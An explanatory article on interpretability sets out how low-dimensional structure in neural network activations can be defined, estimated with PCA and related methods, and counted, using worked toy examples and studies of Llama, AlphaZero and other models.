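# Low-dimensional subspaces in neural network activations and how to find them

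## What it can mean for activations to be low-dimensional

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called the activation vector, whose length, d, ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands in language models. Nobody can make sense of such a list by looking at it, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute, look for shorter descriptions. Many start by assuming that activation vectors are low-dimensional, meaning that far fewer than d numbers account for nearly all the variation in these vectors across inputs.

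The assumption that activations are low-dimensional can mean at least four things. Each requires different evidence and methods, and a network can satisfy one while violating the other three.

### Activation vectors and the matrix they form

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a starting vector of length d, the embedding. A series of blocks then modifies that vector. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running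 sum the residual stream.

A transformer layer has several kinds of activation vector for each token: the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, all of length d. A finding about one may not hold for the others. An attention block consists of parallel heads, and as Elhage and colleagues note, a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Its output is therefore low-dimensional whatever the network has learned. The residual stream sums the outputs of many heads and MLP blocks and has no such built-in limit.

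The individual coordinates of the residual stream mean little, because rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would change the coordinates without changing the network's behaviour. Questions about its dimension are therefore about directions, which can point anywhere in the space.

To study those directions, researchers run the network on many inputs, record one activation vector per token, and stack the vectors as the rows of an n × d matrix A. For example, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors of each kind from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with d = 4,096. They subtracted the mean vector from every row, which centers the points on the origin.

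A subspace is a flat set through the origin, such as a line, a plane, or the equivalent in more dimensions. A basis is a smallest set of directions whose weighted sums reach every point in the subspace, and the number of directions in the basis, k, is the subspace's dimension. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means replacing the vector with the nearest point in the subspace. For example, projecting (3, 4, 5) onto the plane through the first two coordinate axes gives (3, 4, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 5). If the remainder is short for every data point, the data lie near the subspace.

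The rank of A is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains every row exactly. Rank is too strict a measure for real data, because a little noise in each coordinate raises it to d. In practice, saying that activations lie in a low-dimensional subspace means that they lie near one, within a tolerance that the researcher chooses.

### Four claims

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the token naming a weekday. The word has no settled definition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three without committing to any. A common simplification gives each feature one direction. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) adopts it and writes an activation vector as a = c₁f₁ + … + cₘfₘ, where the f's are feature directions and the c's measure how active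 each feature is. For the whole data set this becomes A = CF, with one row of C for each activation vector and one row of F for each feature.

The *flat-subspace claim* is that all activation vectors at a layer lie near one subspace of k dimensions, with k much smaller than d. In the matrix equation, the same k directions are then enough for every input, so the product CF has rank at most k.

The *sparse-sum claim* is that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set, with different inputs using different directions. The set may contain more than d directions. In that case the equation A = CF alone is no constraint, since any d independent directions can produce every vector in the space. The constraint is that almost all the entries in each row of C must be zero. Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions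 cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues produced it in tiny networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When all the features were always active, a network kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis (the standard method for finding directions of largest variance) would. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, despite the overlap between their directions.

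The *curved-set claim* is that activation vectors form a curved set in which a few numbers specify each vector's position. The set's intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to specify a position locally. A coiled wire has intrinsic dimension one because distance along the wire determines position, but no straight line runs close to all of it.

The *concept claim* is that the part of an activation vector that carries one concept, or on which one task depends, occupies few directions. It places no constraint on the rest of the vector. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two older language models, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months likewise. Such a circle needs two directions. They therefore define a feature of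 any dimension as a function from some of the inputs to a short list of numbers. They count it as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits the list into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together.

A circle on a plot does not establish that the network uses it, so researchers test this with an intervention: they change an activation vector, or only its part in some subspace, and measure how the output changes. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B weekday and month arithmetic problems, changed the position on the circle partway through the computation, and found that the answers shifted as expected from the circle. The concept claim is the only one of the four with causal wording ("carries", "depends on"). The other three describe the shape of a cloud of points, and they could be true of directions that no later layer uses.

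These claims got mixed up because much of the field grew up around the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels and colleagues describe as having historically combined two statements, that representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that the model's state is a sparse sum of them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the definition he and his co-authors gave in 2022 conflated features being one-dimensional with features behaving linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow by scaling. He thought the linear behaviour mattered far more. The weekday circle contradicts the one-dimensional part but is consistent with features combining by addition.

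*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates) recovers the value of each feature. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, because when feature vectors overlap, a probe for one feature also picks up some of the others.

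### An example in three dimensions

Three sets of points in ordinary space, with d = 3, are enough to pull the geometric claims apart.

A first example is the set of points (s, t, s + t) for all numbers s and t. Each point equals s times (1, 0, 1) plus t times (0, 1, 1), so the points form a plane through the origin. A matrix with any number of these points as rows has rank at most 2.

Points on the three coordinate axes have the form (t, 0, 0), (0, t, 0) or (0, 0, t). If we know which axis a point is on, one number locates it. But no plane contains all three axes, because the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a matrix of rank 3.

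Finally, a single number, t, locates every point on the curve (t, t², t³), but the curve spans all three dimensions. Setting t to 1, 2 and 3 gives the rows (1, 1, 1), (2, 4, 8) and (3, 9, 27). Their determinant is 12, which is nonzero, so the rank is 3. The curve does not lie in a plane that misses the origin either. Every plane has an equation αx + βy + γz = δ. Substituting the curve gives αt + βt² + γt³ = δ, which has at most three solutions, so no plane contains more than three points of the curve.

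The axes and the curve have the same rank, but they differ in how close they lie to a plane. One measure of closeness is the share of the total variance that the best-fitting plane retains. To compare the two examples on this measure, suppose that t takes values evenly between −1 and 1 and that each axis holds a third of the points in the axes example.

| Set of points | Numbers that locate a point | Rank | Variance kept by the best plane |
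|---|---|---|---|
| Plane (s, t, s + t) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Three axes | 1, plus the choice of axis | 3 | 67% |
| Curve (t, t², t³) | 1 | 3 | 97% |

The curve bends only gently over this range, so we can treat it as flat if we accept losing 3% of the variance. We can't do the same for the axes, because their variance is equal in every direction and any plane through the origin loses a third of it.

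### Why none of the claims implies another

The same constructions work in many dimensions. Let d be 1,000, and let "few" mean fewer than ten.

Suppose the activation vectors form a round cloud that fills 100 of the 1,000 dimensions. The flat-subspace claim is true, but writing a typical vector as a sum still takes about 100 directions from any dictionary of practical size, so the sum is not sparse. Locating a point also takes 100 numbers. If the network encoded a concept in the length of the vector, that concept would depend on all 100 dimensions. When k is tiny, the number of directions in the sum and the number of coordinates must also be small. For example, every vector in a three-dimensional subspace is a sum of three directions, and three numbers locate it. Even then, the concept claim could be false, because a concept could lie in the small remainder that "near" allows one to ignore.

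Writing activations as sparse sums of directions does not confine them to a low-dimensional flat subspace. For example, vectors that each use one of a thousand perpendicular axes can together have rank 1,000. Locally, the activations need only a few coordinates, one for each active direction, but they form flat pieces that meet at the origin rather than a curved surface. Sparsity also does not confine a single concept to a few dimensions. If 200 of the axes stand for 200 countries, each vector uses only one of them, but the concept "which country" takes up 200 dimensions.

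A curved set of low intrinsic dimension can also span the whole space. One number specifies a point on the curve (t, t², …, t¹⁰⁰⁰), but the curve has rank 1,000. If t stands for temperature, that one concept takes up all 1,000 dimensions. Sparse sums also fail to describe such curves exactly. In three dimensions, any two directions span a plane through the origin, which meets the curve (t, t², t³) in at most two other points. A dictionary of 100 directions contains 4,950 pairs, so sums of two directions can exactly match at most 9,900 of the curve's infinitely many nonzero points. They can come close to many more, which is roughly what happens when people apply sparse methods to curved data.

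Of these claims, the one about concepts implies the least about the others. Suppose each of 1,000 concepts has its own axis and all of them vary independently on every input. Each concept then occupies a single direction, but the activations together fill all 1,000 dimensions, every input uses every direction, and describing one activation takes 1,000 numbers. Finding a clean direction for one concept therefore doesn't establish anything about the dimension of the activations.

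Further assumptions can connect these claims. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) models an activation vector as a sum of a few curved pieces, one for each active concept, each lying in its own small flat set. If each piece is a straight ray, the model reduces to the sparse sum. If the dimensions of the flat sets add up to more than d, the concepts are in superposition, and the activations as a whole need not fit in any small subspace. So sparsity, curvature and small concept subspaces can all hold even if the flat-subspace claim fails. Bhalla and colleagues use this model to prove results and don't claim that real networks obey it, but there is some evidence for curvature. When they plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and weekdays, they saw smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation vector gradually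 from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday also changed the output probabilities smoothly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports substantial curvature in how language models represent probability distributions, though whether this extends to ordinary text remains open.

### What depends on the answer

Interpretability researchers want to find the variables that a network computes with, and each method for finding them assumes one of these geometries. A method usually returns an answer even when its assumption is wrong. For the points on the three axes, the variance is equal in every direction, so principal component analysis returns three perpendicular directions that are effectively random, even though the axes are obvious in a plot. A method that looks for sparse sums would easily find the axes, but on a round cloud it would return a dictionary of directions that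 match no structure in the data.

This problem matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each design builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged. The popular TopK design allows the same number of active directions on every input, which suits concepts of equal dimension. Real concepts seem to differ in dimension, since earlier work had found truth along a single direction, weekdays in a plane, and several axes behind a model's refusals. In experiments on artificial data and on real activations, autoencoders systematically missed the concepts that did not fit their design's assumption. Curved concepts cause a different problem. According to Bhalla and colleagues, an autoencoder can reproduce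 a curve accurately and still break it into fragments, and intervening on one fragment then pushes the activation vector off the curve instead of along it.

Even when activations do lie in a flat subspace, a researcher who knows the subspace still may not know which directions within it the network uses. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) span the plane in the example, but so do (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). If the network computes with s and t, a researcher cannot tell that from the plane alone. Identifying the right pair requires a further assumption or evidence, such as sparsity, labels for the concept, or an intervention.

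## How a subspace is estimated from samples

Even if the flat-subspace claim is true at some layer of a network, a researcher who wants to use the subspace still has to estimate it from a finite number of recorded activation vectors, none of which lies in it exactly. Statisticians have long studied this problem, and most of what they know about it applies to activations, with some important exceptions.

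### The model and the standard estimator

The usual model of a single activation vector is

a = μ + z₁b₁ + … + zₖbₖ + ε.

Here μ is the average vector, b₁ to bₖ are a basis of the subspace, the z's are numbers that vary with the input, and ε is noise, a random vector assumed to have no preferred direction. Researchers can read a network's activations without measurement error, so ε stands for everything else that the network represents at that layer. That remainder may well have structure, so theorems that assume structureless noise are only a guide.

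The standard estimator is principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson published in 1901 and which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive from scratch. Starting from the n × d matrix of activations, it has three steps:

1. Centre the matrix by subtracting the average row from every row.
2. Factor the centred matrix A as UDVᵀ. This is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which exists for every matrix. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are d perpendicular directions of length 1 in activation space. D is zero except on its diagonal, which lists the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Row i of UD gives the coordinates of sample i along the directions in V.
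3. Keep the first k columns of V. These are the top k principal components, and their span is the estimated subspace. The samples' variance along component j is σⱼ²/(n − 1).

The procedure finds the k-dimensional subspace closest to the centred points, which is also the one that retains the most variance. By Pythagoras, the squared length of each centred vector is the squared length of its projection plus the squared length of the remainder. The total over all points does not depend on the subspace, so minimising the sum of squared remainders also maximises the sum of squared projections.

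Let Aₖ be the matrix obtained from A by setting every singular value after the k-th to zero. By the Eckart-Young theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to A than Aₖ, where distance is the sum of squared differences between entries. The distance from A to Aₖ is σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …, the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 1, for example, the best matrix of rank 2 is at a distance of 2, which is 1.6% of 127, the sum of the squares of all four. Bandeira and colleagues also prove the theorem for the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. Under that norm, the distance from A to Aₖ is σₖ₊₁.

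Hänni and colleagues point out that the solutions are therefore nested. A researcher who is unsure of k can add a direction without changing those already found.

But the theorem holds for every matrix, including one filled with random numbers, so getting k directions from PCA is not evidence that a k-dimensional subspace exists. We also can't use it to determine how close those directions are to the ones that unlimited data would give.

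### How far off the estimate can be

Comparing two k-dimensional subspaces takes k numbers, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the kth. To compute the angles, take a basis of perpendicular unit vectors for each subspace as the columns of two matrices, V and W. The singular values of VᵀW are the cosines of the angles, as Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) explain in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. For example, a floor and a wall share a line, and their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The largest angle is a strict measure of error because it reaches 90 degrees if the estimate misses one direction completely, even if the other k − 1 are perfect.

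The Davis-Kahan theorem of 1970 bounds these angles. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the true variances along the true principal components, meaning those of the whole population of inputs and not just of the sample. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses the bound in this short form:

sin(largest angle) ≤ 2 × (covariance error) / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

The covariance error is the operator norm of the difference between the sample covariance matrix and the true one. The denominator is the gap between the smallest variance kept and the largest one discarded. The classical version calculates this gap from a mix of true and estimated variances, which makes it awkward to use. Yu and colleagues proved a version that needs only the true gap but adds the factor of 2 to the bound.

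They also showed with a two-dimensional example that this factor cannot be improved. The true variances are 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the estimates are slightly under 2 and exactly 2. The covariance error is barely more than 1, about half the gap between the true variances, but the estimated top direction is the second axis, at a right angle to the true one.

If the spectrum has no gap at k, the best k-dimensional subspace is not unique, even with unlimited data. For example, if the true variances are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the best one-dimensional and three-dimensional subspaces are unique, but the best plane is not, because any direction in the span of the middle two serves equally well as its second direction. Real spectra often come close to having no gap. Bandeira and colleagues plot the variances for 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and the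 plot has no well-defined drop at which to set k.

A small gap between the lowest variance kept and the highest variance dropped makes the estimated subspace unreliable but barely affects the fit. Swapping a direction of variance 2.00 for one of variance 1.99 hardly changes how much variance the subspace retains. We can therefore know that 100 dimensions retain 90% of the variance in a layer and have very little idea which 100 they are. Anyone who wants to interpret the directions or intervene on them needs the gap to be large.

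### How many samples a direction needs

The Davis-Kahan theorem does not give the size of the covariance error. The simplest case to analyze is pure noise with variance 1 in every direction. Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that if d and n both grow while their ratio γ = d/n stays fixed at 1 or less, the sample variances along the principal components spread out between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². With d = 4,096 and n = 10,000, γ is about 0.41 and the range runs from 0.13 to 2.69. The first component then seems to have 21 times the variance of the last, although their true variances are equal. This happens because PCA searches all directions in a 4,096-dimensional space for the one in which the samples vary most, and in a finite sample some directions vary more than others by chance.

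In the simplest spiked covariance model, one direction, u, has extra variance θ, so its total variance is 1 + θ. *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) describes the general version, in which several directions have more variance than the noise and together span the subspace of interest. With one spike, PCA can detect u only if θ exceeds √γ.

Bandeira and colleagues sketch a short argument for this threshold. Let λ be the largest sample variance once the spike is present, and let λ₁, …, λ_d now be the sample variances of the noise alone. When d is large, λ has to satisfy

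(1/d) × the sum over i of λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) = 1/θ.

The left side is largest at the upper edge of the noise range, where it equals 1/√γ, and it shrinks as λ moves away from the range. If 1/θ is larger than 1/√γ, meaning θ is below √γ, the equation has no solution outside the noise range, and the spike is not visible in the spectrum. In simulations with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the threshold √γ is about 0.71. A spike with θ = 1.5 stood apart from the rest of the histogram, but with θ = 0.5 the histogram looked just like one of pure noise.

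Below the threshold, PCA still returns a top component, but a useless one: as d and n grow, it becomes perpendicular to u, according to *Sparse PCA* (2024). Above the threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the top component and u approaches

(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ),

a formula that Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, credits to Paul, Nadler, and Johnstone and Lu. (The preprint by Bandeira and colleagues has γ/θ² in the denominator too, apparently a misprint. The two versions agree when θ = 1.)

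The denominator comes from the case where the strength of u in each sample is known and only the direction of u must be estimated. The natural estimate is the sum of the samples, each weighted by that strength. The squared lengths of the signal and noise in this sum are in a ratio of about θn to d, so the squared cosine is θn/(θn + d), which equals 1/(1 + γ/θ). Not knowing the strengths multiplies this value by the numerator, 1 − γ/θ².

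For d = 4,096 and θ = 1, a direction with twice the variance of any other, the formulas give:

| Samples | γ | Range of noise variances | Top sample variance (truth: 2) | Squared cosine | Angle to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.01 to 3.63 | 3.64 | 0.10 | 72° |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.13 to 2.69 | 2.82 | 0.42 | 50° |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.64 to 1.45 | 2.08 | 0.92 | 16° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0041 | 0.88 to 1.13 | 2.01 | 0.99 | 5° |

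A squared cosine of 0.42 is far better than chance, since a random direction would average 1/4,096. But an intervention along a direction that is 50 degrees off would mostly move the activation vector in directions other than u. The table also shows that small samples exaggerate the top variance. A statistician can correct that number by inverting the formula for its bias. The direction is harder to correct. Bandeira and colleagues note that the estimate falls at random on a cone around u, and that it is unclear how to improve it without prior knowledge of u.

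The threshold also implies that detection requires n > d/θ² samples, which *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) states as a limit on the ratio d/n. For d = 4,096, that means more than 4,096 samples when θ = 1 and more than 409,600 when θ = 0.1. With the 10 million vectors that Wang and colleagues collected from Llama 3.1 8B, where d is also 4,096, the threshold drops to about θ = 0.02.

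These formulas describe the limit of large d and n. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) notes that at any fixed size there is no sharp threshold, and the probability of losing the direction grows gradually. The formulas are still far more informative than Davis-Kahan, which covers the worst case. With 10,000 samples, noise alone makes the covariance error at least 1.69. Since the gap is 1, the theorem bounds the sine by a number above 3, which rules nothing out because a sine never exceeds 1. More generally, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) concludes that the bound justifies PCA when d is much smaller than n but is uninformative when d is much larger.

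### A subspace does not come with a basis

Any estimated subspace has more than one possible basis, as the plane in the earlier example did. The fitted matrix is again CF, where the rows of F are k candidate feature directions. For any invertible k × k matrix R, the product of CR⁻¹ and RF is the same matrix, so RF fits the data as well as F does. This is called the rotation problem, although R need not be a rotation.

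PCA returns one basis, chosen by convention, whose directions are perpendicular and ordered by variance. A network's features need not meet either condition. Suppose two features vary independently, each with variance 1, along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. The principal components are then proportional to (2, 1), with variance 1.6, and (1, −2), with variance 0.4. The first points halfway between the two features, and the second points along their difference. Neither component matches a feature, and collecting more data would not change that.

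If the features are perpendicular and equally strong, like the three axes earlier, the spectrum has no gap inside the subspace and PCA returns an arbitrary basis for it. The theorem of Yu and colleagues therefore guarantees only that the estimated basis is close to the true one after a suitable rotation.

Choosing among bases for the subspace requires a further assumption about the features. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that their strengths are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, as PCA components are. ICA needs the strengths to be non-Gaussian, because a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction looks the same after any rotation.

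In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues tested several methods on a bank of 28 artificial edge detectors. They built the detectors to differ in frequency, angle and phase, so they knew which properties the methods should find. They recorded the bank's activations and generated images to show what changed along each direction that a method found. ICA recovered all three properties. PCA missed the angle, perhaps because its components have to be perpendicular. On the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, ICA found all seven properties that the researchers expected from earlier work, and PCA found five. The researchers judged the images by eye, knowing what they hoped to see, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

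Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) assumes instead that no entry of C or F is negative, so features can only add to one another. Hänni and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that many networks set negative activations to zero, which makes the data non-negative, and that people find a feature that is either present or absent easier to interpret than one that can be present in a negative amount. The constraint excludes most choices of R, though not necessarily all. Finding the best factorization is computationally intractable in general, so programs return a local optimum. The factors are also not nested, so computing k + 1 of them can change the first k. Because the constraint applies to individual coordinates, it is poorly suited to a transformer's residual stream, where the coordinates have no special meaning.

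*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) contains a well-known early use of NMF. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself. Each of its network's 20 blocks outputs 256 non-negative numbers for each of the 64 squares. For each block, the researchers stacked the outputs from 10,000 positions into a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns, then approximated it with 36 factors. Because each row belongs to a square, they could display a factor by shading the board.

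Some of the factors made sense to a chess player. One in the first block marked squares the opponent could reach by short diagonal moves, and related factors in later blocks covered longer diagonal moves. Another, in the third block, tracked how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But most factors in later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the number of factors may have been wrong, that the activations may no longer have lined up with the squares, or that the factors were too complex to read in isolation. They also say that an interpretation becomes definitive only after quantitative tests, ideally interventions on the input. They chose to use 36 factors, so the study is not evidence that AlphaZero's activations have 36 dimensions.

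NMF recovered none of the three properties in the edge-detector test, though it succeeded on some chess factors. These results suggest that no single assumption suits every network. Another possible assumption is sparsity, which underlies the sparse-sum claim.

### What goes wrong on real activations

The simplest mistake is to skip centring. The four points (10, 2), (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, −2) vary only in their second coordinate. Without centring, their top right singular vector is still (1, 0), which accounts for 98% of the total squared length because it points at the mean. After centring, the top direction is (0, 1), which accounts for all of the squared length. If a layer's mean activation is long compared with the spread around it, skipping centring would make the activations look almost one-dimensional.

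Outliers also distort the estimated subspace, even after centring. PCA minimizes squared distances, so a vector 100 times as long as the others counts as much as 10,000 of them. One such vector can determine the first component almost entirely. This is a risk in transformers, where a few coordinates take enormous values on some tokens.

Robust PCA is a family of methods for estimating a subspace from data that contains outliers. The version that Candès and colleagues introduced in 2009 splits the data matrix into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S, which is meant to absorb the outliers. It minimizes the sum of the singular values of L plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute entries of S. The first term favours a low-rank L, and the second favours an S that is mostly zeros. This works if the outliers are scattered around the matrix. If they occur in the same few coordinates across samples,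 they fill whole columns, and a matrix with only a few nonzero columns also has low rank. The method then cannot reliably assign them to S, and they may remain in the estimated subspace.

A cruder remedy is to scale every centred vector to length 1 before running PCA, so that an outlier counts no more than any other sample. Feng builds a range of methods on these scaled vectors, which statisticians call spatial signs. The methods suit data shaped like a stretched sphere with unusually many points far from the centre. For such data, scaling changes the variances along the principal directions but preserves the directions and their order. It also discards the vectors' lengths, along with anything the network encodes in them.

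The sample sizes in the table above also assume that the samples are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. They share a topic, a language and an author, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the extreme case where all the tokens in a text had the same activation vector, a million tokens from texts of 1,000 tokens each would amount to only 1,000 samples. With d = 4,096, the threshold for θ would rise from 0.064 to about 2, and a direction that a million independent samples would estimate to within 5 degrees would be undetectable. Real text falls between this case and full independence, probably at a different point for each direction. For the same reason, the Marchenko-Pastur range is too narrow when computed from the number of tokens, and chance similarities within a few texts can be mistaken for real directions.

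The AlphaZero study has the same weakness, since its 640,000 vectors came from only 10,000 boards. Dey and colleagues avoided it by taking one random location from each of a million images. For language models, the equivalent is to take a few tokens from each of many texts. A researcher can measure the problem by splitting the texts, rather than the tokens, into two halves, running PCA on each half, and computing the principal angles between the two subspaces. Large angles mean that the subspace depends on which texts were sampled.

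## How the number of dimensions is counted

PCA returns as many directions as a researcher requests, so it doesn't determine the number of dimensions. Papers that call activations low-dimensional usually calculate that number from the spectrum, the ordered list of variances along the principal components. Several methods reduce this list to one number, and their results on the same data can differ by a factor of nearly 80.

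### Counts computed from the spectrum

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances. The simplest count is the smallest k for which λ₁ + … + λₖ reaches a chosen share of the total, usually 90% or 99%. This count is small only if the variances in the tail of the spectrum have a small sum. Thousands of directions with almost no variance each can together account for more than 10% of the total, in which case the 90% count must include some of them.

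The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The participation ratio equals k if k variances are equal and the rest are zero. Because the formula squares the variances, the large ones dominate and the tail barely affects the ratio. If one component holds half the total variance, the ratio is below 4 however many directions share the other half. A transformer layer with a few very large coordinates can therefore have a very small participation ratio.

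The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed for signal processing, uses entropy instead. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and compute

exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …).

The result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it reaches the rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Del Giudice (2020) describes effective dimensionality as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the observed structure. Both this measure and the participation ratio fit that description, but they differ in what counts as equivalent.

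The effective rank depends on whether it is computed from the centred activation matrix or from its covariance matrix. The singular values of the activation matrix are proportional to standard deviations, while those of the covariance matrix are variances. Taking square roots flattens the spectrum, so the formula gives a much larger number for the activation matrix. Wang and colleagues use the activation matrix, as is common in work on language models. Roy and Vetterli illustrate the formula with a covariance matrix and prove that it measures the average number of coefficients that matter when one approximates random vectors. Their proof uses shares of variance, so it does not cover the version computed from the activation matrix.

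The counts can differ widely for the same spectrum. Suppose that d = 4,096 and the i-th variance is proportional to 1/i, which is a power law (a spectrum that falls as a fixed power of the component's rank). The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/4,096 is 8.895 and the sum of the squares is 1.645, so the participation ratio is 8.895²/1.645, or about 48. Reaching 90% of the variance requires a partial sum of 8.006, which takes 1,683 components. The table also gives the counts for a spectrum with an obvious break, in which ten directions have variance 100 and the other 4,086 have variance 1.

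| Count | Variances 1/i | Ten strong directions, flat remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 48 | 249 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 431 | 2,057 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 1,683 | 3,588 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 3,139 | 3,962 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 3,748 | 4,046 |

Depending on the counting method, a paper could correctly report that the power-law activations use 1% or 92% of their dimensions. Readers therefore learn very little from the term "low-dimensional" unless the author specifies the method.

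Looking for the "elbow" where a plotted spectrum flattens doesn't give a reliable count for a power law, because the elbow's position depends on how many components are plotted. Suppose we define the elbow as the point farthest below the straight line joining the two ends of the plot. If we plot the first N variances of the 1/i spectrum, the elbow falls at component √N, so it is at 10 when we plot 100 components and at 64 when we plot all 4,096. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line and has no elbow.

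The spectrum in the right-hand column does have a natural cut, after the tenth direction, but none of the counts matches it, because they measure how evenly the variance is spread and the 4,086 weak directions together hold a lot of variance.

### Counting by the effect on the model's output

Variance may be the wrong currency anyway. Wang and colleagues also count how many components a language model needs in order to keep predicting well. They replace the activation vectors at one place in the model with their projections onto the top k components, run the rest of the model, and measure its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. The fraction of loss recovered is

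(loss with zeros − loss with the projection) / (loss with zeros − original loss),

where "loss with zeros" means the loss after setting the activation vector to zero. The count is the smallest k that recovers, say, 99%.

The number of components needed to recover the loss can differ a good deal from the spectral counts. At a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of d, but 39% of the components recovered 99% of the loss.

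The percentage doesn't show how much the loss still increases, though. If the original loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 10, recovering 99% leaves a loss of 2.08. If zeroing raises it only to 2.5, the same 99% leaves 2.005. When two places in a network are compared, the same percentage may therefore be a much stricter standard for one than for the other. The method also adds components in order of variance, so if a network relied only on components 1 and 3,000, the count would be about 3,000, even though two directions would be enough.

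### Rules that assume a noise model

Statisticians have rules that return a definite k by comparing the spectrum with what noise alone would produce, so each rule requires an assumption about the noise. Given enough samples, all the rules below return ten on the spectrum with ten strong directions. The power-law spectrum shows how they behave when the remainder also has structure.

The psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965. His version simulated data with the same variances as the original but no correlations, and kept a component if its variance beat the simulated average. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe the permutation version that is now common:

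1. Shuffle the entries within each column of the data matrix separately. Each coordinate keeps its values, but the coordinates no longer vary together.
2. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and repeat with fresh shuffles, 19 times by default.
3. Keep the first component if its singular value exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled first singular values. Then compare the second with the shuffled second ones, and continue until a component fails.

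For decades, the evidence for this procedure came from simulations. Dobriban (2017) then proved, in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, that it keeps the components that clearly exceed the noise if the number of dimensions is large relative to the number of samples and each component spreads over many coordinates. Recorded activations often violate the first condition. For example, Wang and colleagues' 10 million vectors outnumber their 4,096 dimensions by more than 2,000 to one. The theorem does not cover this case, and Dobriban's simulations show that the method sometimes fails there. It fails because shuffling leaves the signal's variance in each column, so the shuffled matrix overstates the noise and the method discards weaker components.

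With unlimited samples, if every coordinate has the same variance, the shuffled matrix has that variance in every direction. The rule therefore keeps the components with above-average variance, of which the 1/i spectrum has 460. Rotating the same points so that their principal components line up with the coordinate axes makes the coordinates uncorrelated. Shuffling then leaves the spectrum unchanged, and the rule keeps essentially nothing. The residual stream has no privileged coordinates, so it's hard to see either number as a property of the network.

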